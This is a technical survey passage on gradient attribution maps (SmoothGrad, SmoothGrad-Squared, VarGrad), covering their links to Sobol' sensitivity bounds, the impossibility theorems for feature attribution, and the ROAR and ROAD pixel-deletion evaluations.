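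These inequalities come from work on simulation models. Kucherenko and Iooss credit the upper bound for uniform and normal inputs to Sobol' and Kucherenko, and note that no constant smaller than $\sigma^2$ would work for normal inputs. The 2024 paper *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* proves a more general version in a few lines. It holds all the other features fixed and subtracts the average over feature $i$ from the score. The remainder has mean zero and the same slope as the score, so a one-dimensional Poincaré inequality bounds its variance by a constant times its mean squared slope. For uniform noise, the best constant is $12/\pi^2$ times the noise variance, about 22 per cent larger than for Gaussian noise of the same variance.

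*Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* (Kucherenko and Song, 2016) states the lower bound for normal inputs with any mean, but Kucherenko and Iooss point out that the proof works only when the mean is zero. They replace it with a weaker bound, which for $x_1$ would be 0.015 instead of 0.25. The replacement is unnecessary, because subtracting the mean from the input before starting the proof restores the original result.

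Roustant, Gamboa and Iooss (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices*, give the original bound for any mean. They also observe that it bounds only the first-order effect, and they improve it by adding averaged second derivatives. In the notation used for SmoothHess, their result is

$$T_i \;\ge\; \sigma^2 m_i^2 + \sigma^4\sum_{j \ne i}\bar H_{ij}^2.$$

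For $x_1$ this gives $0.25 + 0.0625$, which is the exact total effect. But in a large image the estimates of $\bar H_{ij}$ are very noisy, and squaring them turns their errors into a large positive bias, so the computed "lower bound" could far exceed the true effect.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) presents an attribution method for images that estimates Sobol' indices directly from the network's outputs, without gradients. However, these indices describe the perturbations the method applies to the image, not Gaussian noise.

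### What small and large values show

Engineers use the upper bound to find variables they can safely ignore, which *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) calls "low-cost" screening. SmoothGrad-Squared supports the same inference. If the root mean squared slope of a feature is 0.01 and $\sigma = 0.1$, redrawing the noise in that feature changes the score by a root mean square of at most 0.0014. This bound includes interactions, because a variable with a negligible total index contributes to the variance neither directly nor in combination with other variables, as *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) explains.

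The guarantee applies only at the chosen noise level. The score $\min(x, 1)$ is flat at $x = 3$, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ its SmoothGrad-Squared value is about 0.00003, even though lowering $x$ to zero would lower the score from 1 to 0. With $\sigma = 2$ the value rises to 0.16, because many noisy copies now fall below 1, where the score is not flat. *SAM* (2020), which examines how attribution maps respond to their settings, reports that SmoothGrad maps of real networks also changed a lot when $\sigma$ moved from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3. The maps of robust versions of the same networks were much more consistent.

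Many features with tiny SmoothGrad-Squared values can also matter together. Suppose a model's score is the sum of all 150,528 colour values of an image, divided by 388. The slope for each colour value is only 0.0026, so its SmoothGrad-Squared value is 0.0000066. Yet noise in all the colour values together gives the score a variance of about $\sigma^2$, as much as noise in a single feature with slope 1. To screen out a group of features, we therefore have to add up their SmoothGrad-Squared values. By the Hermite expansion, the total effect of the group is at most $\sigma^2$ times this sum.

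Finally, the bound applies to the true average, and a small sample can miss the few copies with large gradients. Suppose a feature has slope 10 on a linear piece that one noisy copy in a hundred reaches, and slope zero elsewhere. Its true SmoothGrad-Squared value is 1, but a run with 15 copies gives exactly zero 86 per cent of the time. In a test with four variables, Kucherenko and Iooss found that the estimated bound did not stay above the true total effect with fewer than 30 sample points. Hooker and colleagues' experiments and the Saliency Library's default setting both use fewer than 30 copies.

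A large SmoothGrad-Squared value is weaker evidence than a small one. The sum for $\sigma^2 q_i$ counts a term of order $k_i$ that many times, so fine detail in the score inflates it. In the ripple example with $\sigma = 0.05$, the ripple accounts for a third of $q$ but only 2 per cent of the score's variance. The inflation can reverse a ranking. For the score

$$x_1 + 0.05\sin 100x_2$$

at the origin with the same noise, the SmoothGrad-Squared values are 1 for $x_1$ and 12.5 for $x_2$, yet the total effect of $x_2$ is only half that of $x_1$. VarGrad also ranks $x_2$ first, with values of 0 and 12.5. SmoothGrad gets the order right because the slopes of the sine wave cancel.

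Kucherenko and Iooss warn that ranking variables by mean squared slope and by total effect may give very different results when a model is highly nonlinear. The two rankings can still agree when the upper bound on the total effect is loose. In one of their test functions, the bound was nearly five times the total effect for every variable, so the ranking was correct even though the bound for the top variable was 383 per cent of the variance.

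A feature with a VarGrad value near zero can still be important, as $3x_3$ shows. But since $T_i - V_i \le \sigma^2 v_i$, a small VarGrad value does mean that the feature interacts little with others at this noise level. The interval is then also narrow, so $\sigma^2 m_i^2$ alone is a good estimate of the feature's effect.

### How often the slope reverses

Both unsigned maps are the same for $f$ and $-f$, so they can't show direction. SmoothGrad gives the average direction, and viewing the unsigned maps alongside it shows how far the gradients of individual noisy copies may depart from that average.

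Suppose that $m_i$ is positive, and let $P$ be the probability that the slope at a noisy copy is positive. Negative slopes can only lower the average, so $m_i$ is at most the average we would get by setting them to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most $\sqrt{q_i P}$. Hence $P \ge m_i^2/q_i$, and the probability that the slope is zero or has the opposite sign to $m_i$ is at most

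$$1 - \frac{m_i^2}{q_i} = \frac{v_i}{q_i}.$$

The same argument works when $m_i$ is negative. This is a case of Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far to one side of its mean.

For $x_1$ in the three-feature example, the slope is $-1 + \epsilon_2$. The bound is $0.25/1.25 = 0.20$, while the true probability of a positive slope is 0.023. For $x_2$, the bound is 0.059 and the true probability is 0.00003. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution of slopes. It is exact for a ReLU unit with its input on the kink, where $v/q = 0.5$ and half the copies have a slope of zero. None of the copies has a negative slope, though, so a high ratio doesn't prove that reversals occur.

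The bound also holds for the actual copies in a run if we replace the probability with the fraction of copies. A program that still has the individual gradients should count their signs instead, which requires one more running total. The ratio is useful when only the finished maps remain. A ratio above one half does not guarantee that most slopes agree with the sign of $m_i$. If the mean gradient is as small relative to the mean squared gradient as Hooker and colleagues suggest for many photographs, the ratio would be close to 1 for much of the image.

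SmoothGrad can estimate a feature's average direction reliably even when the direction often reverses between noisy copies. Suppose the slopes for a feature are normally distributed with a mean one third of their standard deviation. About 37 per cent of the slopes then have the opposite sign to the mean, however many copies we draw, but with 50 copies the SmoothGrad value has the wrong sign only about 1 per cent of the time.

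### Reading the mean and variance together

To read the maps together, we compare $|m_i|$ with $\sqrt{v_i}$, which has the same units. A large mean with a small variance indicates a stable direction: raising the feature slightly has the effect given by the sign of $m_i$ at nearly all noisy copies. A small mean with a large variance indicates that the direction depends on where in the noisy neighbourhood we are. If both are small, so is $q_i$, and the feature has little influence at this noise level. Four cases with $\sigma = 0.5$ illustrate this:

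| Score and input | Feature | $m_i$ | $v_i$ | $v_i/q_i$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(2, -1, 0)$ | $x_3$ | 3 | 0 | 0 | Always raises the score |
| $x_1x_2 + 3x_3$ at $(2, -1, 0)$ | $x_1$ | −1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Usually lowers the score |
| $x_1x_2$ at $(0, 0)$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | Direction depends on $x_2$ |
| $0.01x_1$ at any input | $x_1$ | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | Stable direction, little influence |

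The last row shows why the ratio isn't enough by itself. It measures how consistent a feature's direction is, and a feature that hardly matters can still have a consistent direction.

A small mean with a large variance has several possible causes. For $x_1x_2$ at the origin, the direction of each feature's effect depends on the other feature. For $x_1^2$ at zero, the direction depends on the feature itself, since raising $x_1$ raises the score only when $x_1$ is already positive. For the sine wave in $x_2$ above, the direction reverses every few hundredths of a unit, which may be too fine a scale to matter. The three maps can't distinguish these cases, so a large VarGrad value by itself isn't evidence of an interaction.

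Several studies use the mean and spread of explanations together, though the spread usually comes from a source other than noise added to the input. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (2024) trains networks with methods that yield a range of outputs for one input, computes an explanation for each output, and maps the mean and standard deviation. It treats a high mean as evidence that a feature influenced the prediction, and a high standard deviation as a sign that the feature's importance is uncertain. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) computes the same two maps over repeated random passes or several networks. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) describes earlier work by Chakraborty and colleagues that compares mean and variance maps across Bayesian neural networks to find reliably important regions.

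People read a VarGrad map in nearly the opposite way, treating bright areas as important. Huang and Liu even use high variance as a reason to keep a feature. The mathematics better supports the reading in the uncertainty studies, where the variance qualifies the mean rather than replacing it.

Two of these studies also divide the standard deviation by the mean to get a single number, the coefficient of variation. If $c = \sqrt{v_i}/|m_i|$, then

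$$\frac{v_i}{q_i} = \frac{c^2}{1 + c^2},$$

so the coefficient of variation contains the same information as the bound on reversals. A value of 0.5 limits them to 20 per cent and a value of 1 to 50 per cent.

However, VarGrad measures variation between noisy inputs to one fixed network, while these studies measure variation between networks or random passes for one input. A low VarGrad value therefore doesn't show that a retrained network would give the same explanation. We could measure variation between both inputs and networks by computing the maps for several networks. The total variance of the slopes is then the average of the VarGrad maps plus the variance between the SmoothGrad maps.

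### What a stable sign leaves open

The sign of a gradient describes the effect of a small change to a feature, not the effect of its presence, even if every noisy copy gives the same sign. The score $4x - x^2$ is 3 at $x = 3$, and setting the feature to zero would reduce it to 0. But the slope at $x = 3$ is −2, because the score peaks at $x = 2$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, SmoothGrad is also −2 and the bound on reversals is 0.20. A user who read the negative value as evidence against the class would be wrong. Measuring what a feature contributes requires a reference value that stands for its absence, and none of the three maps uses one.

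The average direction can also differ from the direction at the input itself. Suppose a one-feature score has slope 1 within 0.1 of the input and slope −1 elsewhere. With $\sigma = 0.5$, about 84 per cent of noisy copies fall outside that range, and SmoothGrad is −0.68, even though raising the feature by 0.05 would raise the score. The ratio $v/q$ is 0.53, which at least indicates that the sign may not be stable.

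The sign also does not describe causes in the world. Sarpong and Commey write that gradient-based attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and even more rarely satisfy. For example, a model could predict lower risk for patients who take a certain drug because doctors prescribe it mainly to healthier people. The negative slope would correctly describe how the prediction changes when someone edits the patient's record, but it would not show that the drug works.

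### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some widely used signed methods can't reliably answer questions about direction either. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the score and the average score over some baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that divides the score among the features using a rule from game theory.

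Completeness makes the values depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. For a one-feature score $f$ at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0, any complete method must give the feature the value $f(1) - f(0)$. If the score has slope 1 near the input and $f(1) = 1$, the value is −2 when $f(0) = 3$ and 2 when $f(0) = -1$. The model behaves identically near the input in both cases, and a ReLU network can represent either. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features, showing that for sufficiently flexible models, any attribution for a feature is compatible with any behaviour near the input.

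No test based on such an attribution can therefore do better than guessing, in the worst case, at whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the score. By the theorem, the test's worst-case probability of being right among models where the score rises and its worst-case probability among models where it falls add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for a family of simple one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient, where the sign of any complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

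The theorems don't apply to SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, because none of the three is complete. For the score $3x$, SmoothGrad is 3 at every input, even where the score equals its baseline average. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are never negative, so their values can't add up to a negative difference between the score and its baseline average. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is too broad. The original paper gives the plain gradient as a counterexample, because it perfectly separates features that affect the score from features that don't, for small enough changes.

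For the unsigned maps, though, the symmetry between $f$ and $-f$ gives an equally strong negative result about direction. Both scores have the same $q$ and $v$, so a test that uses only these maps must give the same answer for both, and its two worst-case probabilities also add up to at most 1. The proof requires neither completeness nor linearity. The result does not apply to whether a feature matters at all, and the upper bound on the total effect still holds for that question.

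Bilodeau and colleagues also tested five methods, including SmoothGrad but neither of its unsigned variants. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether raising it increased the output on average. They checked whether the feature's attribution predicted this result, and ran a similar test of whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

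The image result counts against relying on the sign of SmoothGrad for individual pixels. It may partly reflect how little a single pixel affects the output. The researchers also suggest that gradients are more informative for models of tabular data because those models are simpler. They didn't check whether SmoothGrad did better on pixels with a low ratio of $v$ to $q$, where we would expect it to, given the bound on reversals.

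*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that attributions to groups can succeed. The three-feature example has a mild form of this problem, since the total effects count the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ twice, although it belongs to the pair.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model. Two forward passes are enough to find out whether raising one feature by a given amount raises the score, fewer than any of the noise-averaged maps requires. Checking for sensitivity anywhere in a range takes more evaluations. They consider a model whose output can't change faster than its input, and look for an output change of more than 1 per cent when the feature moves by up to 5 per cent. By their formula, five random evaluations detect such a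 feature at least 92 per cent of the time and never give a false positive. Ten pixels that may act together, such as a watermark, require about 20,000 evaluations.

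## Experiments that delete pixels and retrain the model

If a map ranks the pixels of a photograph correctly, deleting the top-ranked pixels should make the photograph harder to classify. Hooker and colleagues used this idea in a large test, where SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than every other method. However, a network retrained on the damaged images can also learn from the shape of the deleted region. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) made that shape harder to see and found that the ranking of methods was exactly reversed for maps based on Integrated Gradients.

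### How ROAR works

Such a test needs the least computation if it deletes pixels and runs the original network on the damaged image. But that network was not trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

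Their test, ROAR (Remove And Retrain), has these steps:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Sort the pixels of each image by their value in the map, highest first.
3. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the mean of each colour channel.
4. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
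5. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies.

A lower final accuracy means a better map. Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on three datasets: ImageNet (1.28 million training photographs), Food-101 (75,750 photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (47,386 photographs of birds). They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each alone and in SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions computed from 15 noisy copies of each image. As controls they used a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which detects edges, because neither depends on the network. In total, they made 540 altered datasets and trained 2,700 networks.

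The first test of the procedure used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class. Features were deleted in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held steady until all the uninformative features, 75 per cent of the total, were gone.

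A retrained network can also use information that the original ignored. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are gone, which is why ROAR uses several deletion levels. ROAR therefore measures how much class information a ranking removes from the data, and provides only indirect evidence about the network that produced the maps.

### The ROAR results

On ImageNet, the retrained networks reached the following accuracies, in per cent:

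| Share of pixels deleted | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.65 | 72.94 | 69.35 | 69.24 |
| 30% | 71.02 | 72.22 | 60.28 | 57.48 |
| 50% | 69.13 | 70.97 | 41.55 | 39.23 |
| 70% | 67.06 | 70.72 | 29.45 | 30.13 |
| 90% | 63.53 | 66.75 | 11.09 | 10.41 |

Deleting the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient reduced accuracy less than deleting pixels at random, at every level of deletion. With 90 per cent of pixels deleted, the retrained model's accuracy was 68.20 per cent for Integrated Gradients, 70.38 per cent for Guided Backpropagation and 65.94 per cent for the edge filter. SmoothGrad did worse than the plain gradient, although it takes 15 times as many gradient computations.

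The pattern was the same on the other datasets. With 90 per cent of the pixels deleted, random deletion left 68.37 per cent accuracy on Food-101 and 38.12 per cent on Birdsnap. Deletion guided by SmoothGrad-Squared left 8.34 and 12.40 per cent, and deletion guided by VarGrad left 15.69 and 9.23 per cent. Applying either variant to Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation also greatly improved on the original method. On Birdsnap, the versions based on Guided Backpropagation did best, leaving about 5.2 per cent.

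Hooker and colleagues attribute the similar results of the two variants to the small mean gradient on many images. But on Food-101, with 70 per cent of the pixels deleted, accuracy was 38.88 per cent for SmoothGrad-Squared and 52.05 per cent for VarGrad. That gap is much larger than the reported spread between training runs.

They said less about why the variants work so well, and left the question to future work. They noticed that both appeared to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted scattered pixels. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, suggest how this difference could affect the score. Their own ROAR tests on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap did not include the two variants, but smooth, coarse maps beat a grainy map made by a closely related method. They suspect that deleting pixels according to a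 grainy map leaves parts of each feature visible, so a retrained network can still recognise it.

Part of a map's high ROAR score could therefore come from deleting compact regions. The random control deletes scattered pixels, and the Sobel control deletes edges. A better control would delete a compact patch in the middle of the photograph, where the main object often is. Without such a control, we cannot tell how much of the variants' advantage comes from finding the right pixels and how much from deleting neighbouring pixels together.

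### Keeping the top pixels instead

In an appendix, Hooker and colleagues report the opposite test, Keep And Retrain, which keeps the pixels that a map ranks highest and replaces the rest with the channel mean. Higher accuracy now indicates a better map. The two variants do much worse on this test. When 10 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet images were kept, accuracy was 63.60 per cent for a random selection, 67.63 for plain gradients, 70.47 for SmoothGrad, 63.25 for SmoothGrad-Squared and 53.38 for VarGrad.

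The VarGrad figure may be an error. The two variants are within 0.2 points of each other at the other four levels on ImageNet, and they are also close on the other datasets in this test. A misprint for 63.38 or a failed training run would explain the outlier. Even at 63.38, VarGrad would do no better than random selection.

ROAR with 90 per cent deleted and Keep And Retrain with 10 per cent kept both leave a tenth of the pixels, from opposite ends of the ranking. On the two smaller datasets, the accuracies were:

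| Map | Birdsnap, top tenth left | Birdsnap, bottom tenth left | Food-101, top tenth left | Food-101, bottom tenth left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 | 68.13 | 68.37 |
| Plain gradient | 57.51 | 56.08 | 78.82 | 78.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 64.64 | 65.02 | 83.30 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 55.32 | 12.40 | 73.05 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 55.03 | 9.23 | 74.24 | 15.69 |

For the random ranking, the top and bottom tenths are equivalent, so the differences of up to 0.9 points in the first row are a rough measure of the experiment's noise.

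The bottom tenth of pixels ranked by SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad is nearly useless to a new network. The top tenth is useful, but less useful than the top tenth from a plain gradient map or a SmoothGrad map. The two variants are therefore good at finding pixels that can be ignored, but there is much less evidence that they rank the most informative pixels highest. For SmoothGrad-Squared, this fits the bound in the previous section, where a small value limits how much a feature can affect the score, but fine detail in the score can inflate a large value.

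The arrangement of the pixels probably matters too. A random tenth of the pixels is spread over the whole picture, so a network can still make out the rough layout. The top tenth in a map that highlights whole objects may be bunched on one part of the object. Bunching would help a map in ROAR and hurt it in Keep And Retrain.

Hooker and colleagues set Keep And Retrain aside because it distinguished poorly between methods. This is fair when most pixels are kept, but when only a tenth are kept on Birdsnap, the accuracies range from 37 to 65 per cent. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) also objects to the dismissal, and argues that ROAR only seemed to distinguish so much better because Hooker and colleagues compared maps with negative values to maps without any.

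### Where negative values go in the ranking

When ROAR sorts a signed attribution map from highest to lowest, pixels with values near zero land in the middle and strongly negative pixels come last. Deleting the top 90 per cent leaves the most negative 10 per cent, which may be among the pixels that affect the score most.

The SmoothGrad row of the table suggests that this happened. On Birdsnap, a network trained on the most positive tenth of pixels reached 64.64 per cent accuracy and one trained on the most negative tenth reached 65.02, compared with 66.65 for undamaged images. The two sets of pixels were therefore about equally useful, and either was almost as good as the whole photograph. SmoothGrad's poor ROAR score does not show that pixels with large values of either sign are unimportant.

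Cai and colleagues call this the sign issue and explain how it can make an image easier to classify. For example, the long stroke of a handwritten 7 also looks like a 1. If the network treats the stroke mainly as evidence for 1, the stroke gets positive values in pictures of ones and negative values in pictures of sevens. ROAR then deletes it from the ones and leaves it in the sevens, so the stroke is a better sign of a 7 in the new dataset than in the original. They prove this for a feature shared by two classes, assuming that the deletion removes it completely from the class it mainly supports.

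In their own ROAR runs with 90 per cent of pixels deleted, the retrained model was more accurate when SmoothGrad chose the pixels to delete than when they were chosen at random, on all three datasets they tried. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy was 84.16 per cent with SmoothGrad and 63.34 per cent with random deletion.

Hooker and colleagues had already examined whether the sign matters by squaring single maps without averaging over noise. Squaring ranks pixels by absolute value, so strongly negative pixels move to the top. All three basic methods improved and became slightly better than random. Guided Backpropagation in particular improved by 8.43 points with 90 per cent of pixels deleted. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the magnitude of a value may indicate importance far better than its sign, and that negative values may matter as much as positive ones.

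That conclusion is reasonable for ROAR, which measures accuracy over all classes. Evidence against one class is often evidence for another, so a good ranking has to place both kinds high enough to be deleted. Direction may still matter to someone who wants to know why the network chose a particular class.

Removing the sign from a single map accounts for only a small part of the variants' success. Comparing SmoothGrad-Squared with the absolute value of SmoothGrad, $|m_i|$, which removes the sign after averaging, would show how much SmoothGrad-Squared gains by keeping positive and negative slopes from cancelling. Hooker and colleagues didn't test $|m_i|$. They squared either single maps or the individual maps within an average.

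Cai and colleagues did rank SmoothGrad by absolute value, but in a cheaper test that retrains only the network's last layer. With 90 per cent of the pixels deleted, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Random | Absolute value of SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32.87 | 23.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.12 | 20.30 |
| STL-10 | 15.30 | 14.50 |

In Cai and colleagues' experiments, ranking pixels by absolute value clearly beat random deletion only on MNIST. In an example with full retraining, they ranked pixels by the absolute value of Integrated Gradients and reported an accuracy 6 per cent below that of random deletion. Both effects are much smaller than the drops that Hooker and colleagues saw with SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. But Cai and colleagues didn't test either of those methods, and the two studies used different networks and datasets.

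With only 15 copies, there is reason to expect $|m_i|$ to do worse than the variants, because the sampling error of $m_i$ is about $\sqrt{v_i/15}$. If the true average is much smaller than this, $|m_i|$ is mostly sampling error, and its typical size is proportional to $\sqrt{v_i}$. The map would then look like a grainy copy of VarGrad and leave many important pixels in place.

### Class information in the shape of the mask

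A retrained network can use both the pixels that remain and the positions of the deleted ones. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* warned in 2019 that these positions are extra cues, and Rong and colleagues later worked out how the cues affect the score.

Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask that marks the deleted positions, and $x'$ for the image after deletion and filling. The mutual information $I(x'; C)$ measures how much the image reduces our uncertainty about the class. It limits the accuracy of any classifier. With two equally common classes and 0.5 bits of information, for instance, the best possible accuracy is between 75 and 89 per cent. Rong and colleagues split it into three terms:

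$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x').$$

The first term on the right is the feature information, which is the information about the class that we get from the filled image once we know the mask. A deletion test should measure this term. The second is the mask information, which is the information about the class that we get from the mask alone. The third, called the mitigator, is the information about the class that the mask adds once we know the filled image. The identity holds because $I(x'; C) + I(M; C \mid x')$ and $I(M; C) + I(x'; C \mid M)$ both equal the information about the class that we get from the filled image and the mask together.

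The paper illustrates the problem with a task in which the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right. Suppose a perfect map is used to delete the object, leaving an empty background. The feature information is zero, but the mask reveals the side, so the mask information is 1 bit. If the filling is a flat grey patch, the mask is visible in the image and the mitigator is zero. The total is 1 bit, and a retrained network classifies every image correctly even though the object is gone. ROAR would therefore give this perfect map the worst possible score. If the filling blended invisibly into the background, the mitigator would be 1 bit and the total would be zero, as it should be.

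Rong and colleagues measured this mask leakage on real images by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85 per cent for a network trained on full images. They also trained a small network to spot the filled pixels. This network made almost no errors when the filling was a constant, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

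Leakage raises the accuracy of the retrained network, so it makes a map look worse in ROAR and better in Keep And Retrain. It therefore cannot explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad brought ImageNet accuracy down to about 11 per cent, because any leakage from their masks would have raised that figure. It could explain part of the gap between them and SmoothGrad in ROAR, if SmoothGrad's masks leak more. It could also have inflated SmoothGrad's accuracy in Keep And Retrain.

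Signed maps may well leak more information about the class than unsigned ones. When a model outputs probabilities for two classes, the SmoothGrad maps for those classes rank the pixels in opposite orders, so the mask can reveal which class the map explains. Unsigned maps are the same for both classes, so they cannot reveal the class in this way. The contrast is weaker with many classes. None of these studies tests this explanation.

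### A less visible filling

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues filled in the deleted pixels using noisy linear imputation instead of a constant. Each deleted pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to detect the exact averages. The small detection network was much worse at detecting pixels filled this way.

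They tested Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each in its basic form and in the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions. They deleted pixels from the top of the ranking, as in ROAR, and from the bottom, as in Keep And Retrain. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, with retraining and up to half the pixels deleted, the order from best to worst was:

| Filling | Deleted first | Order |
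|---|---|---|
| Constant | Highest | Basic, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad |
| Constant | Lowest | SmoothGrad, basic, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
| Noisy linear | Highest | SmoothGrad, basic, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |
| Noisy linear | Lowest | SmoothGrad, basic, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad |

With constant filling, SmoothGrad came last in one test and first in the other, as we would expect if its masks leak information about the class. With the new filling, SmoothGrad came first in both tests and VarGrad came last in both.

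The accuracies for SmoothGrad support this interpretation. When the top-ranked half of the pixels was deleted, the retrained network reached 74.95 per cent with constant filling and 67.52 with noisy linear filling. When the bottom half was deleted, the figures were 81.34 and 81.31. Noisy linear filling therefore lowered accuracy noticeably only when the important pixels were missing and the network had more to gain from the mask.

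With the new filling, the rank correlation between the two orders of deletion rose from −0.01 to 0.61 across all eight methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The new filling also made retraining nearly unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the highest-ranked pixels were deleted first and 0.94 when the lowest were deleted first. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend skipping retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. They call the resulting procedure ROAD (Remove And Debias).

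The improvement was weaker on Food-101, a dataset of larger photographs that Hooker and colleagues also used. With retraining, the correlation between the two orders of deletion rose from −0.26 to 0.26. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03. According to the ROAD paper, the accuracy curves on this dataset often lie so close together that small differences change the ranking. This makes ROAD rankings on such images hard to rely on.

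### The mixed results for Guided Backpropagation

The ROAD paper contradicts itself on Guided Backpropagation. It lists the VarGrad version among the best methods when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, and adds that these methods also keep higher accuracy when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first. It then says that basic Guided Backpropagation and its VarGrad version perform badly in both tests.

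The paper's accuracy tables cover only the SmoothGrad version of this method, but they suggest what went wrong. Under ROAD, deleting the 10 per cent of pixels that this version ranks highest left 74.57 per cent accuracy, while deleting the lowest-ranked 10 per cent left 71.84, so deleting the pixels ranked least important did more harm. The second statement was probably meant to name the SmoothGrad version instead of the VarGrad version. On that reading, squaring and taking the variance both improve Guided Backpropagation, as Hooker and colleagues also found, even though they make Integrated Gradients worse.

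### Why the two studies disagree

Mask leakage cannot fully explain Hooker and colleagues' result, because the studies disagree even when the filling is similar. When Rong and colleagues used constant filling and deleted the highest-ranked pixels first, a set-up close to ROAR, basic Integrated Gradients still came first. On ImageNet, Hooker and colleagues had found that the two variants did far better, with accuracy falling to 29.41 and 25.25 per cent, against 68.20 for basic Integrated Gradients.

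The studies also differ in image size and network. Rong and colleagues use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 by 32 pixels, while ROAR uses a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A few deleted pixels can cover a whole part of an object in a CIFAR-10 image, so deleting compact regions may give a map less of an advantage there. Rong and colleagues also show results for up to half the pixels, while the most dramatic ROAR figures come from deleting 90 per cent. That difference cannot be the main reason the results disagree, since the variants were already ahead on ImageNet with 10 per cent deleted.

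Most importantly for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad as defined here, Rong and colleagues didn't test plain gradients. Their VarGrad is the variance of Integrated Gradients maps over noisy copies. A reversal for those maps may not hold for plain gradients, since the results for Guided Backpropagation suggest that the underlying method matters. Settling the question would require testing the plain-gradient versions, along with the absolute value of SmoothGrad, on ImageNet with the noisy linear filling.

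So far, the ROAR result supports only the claim that, on three sets of photographs, the pixels with the lowest SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad values contained very little information about the class. The ROAD result rules out the claim that squaring or taking the variance makes every attribution method more accurate. Neither study tests whether a map gives the right direction of influence, because both use only the ranking of the pixels.

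### Other tests and replies to ROAD

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* compares SmoothGrad-Squared with FullGrad in a ROAR test on CIFAR-100, using a nine-layer network and three training runs. FullGrad adds up contributions from the input and from the bias terms in every layer. It reduced accuracy more than SmoothGrad-Squared and the other methods. The standard version takes absolute values in each layer before adding, and its ROAR results were worse without them. Removing the sign before combining maps therefore helped in this test, as it did with SmoothGrad-Squared.

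Between 2024 and 2026, researchers criticised and reused both tests more often than they applied them to SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) compares basic, SmoothGrad and VarGrad versions of several methods on measures that include robustness (how stable a map is) and complexity (how simple it is). A map can do well on both of these measures and still highlight the wrong pixels.

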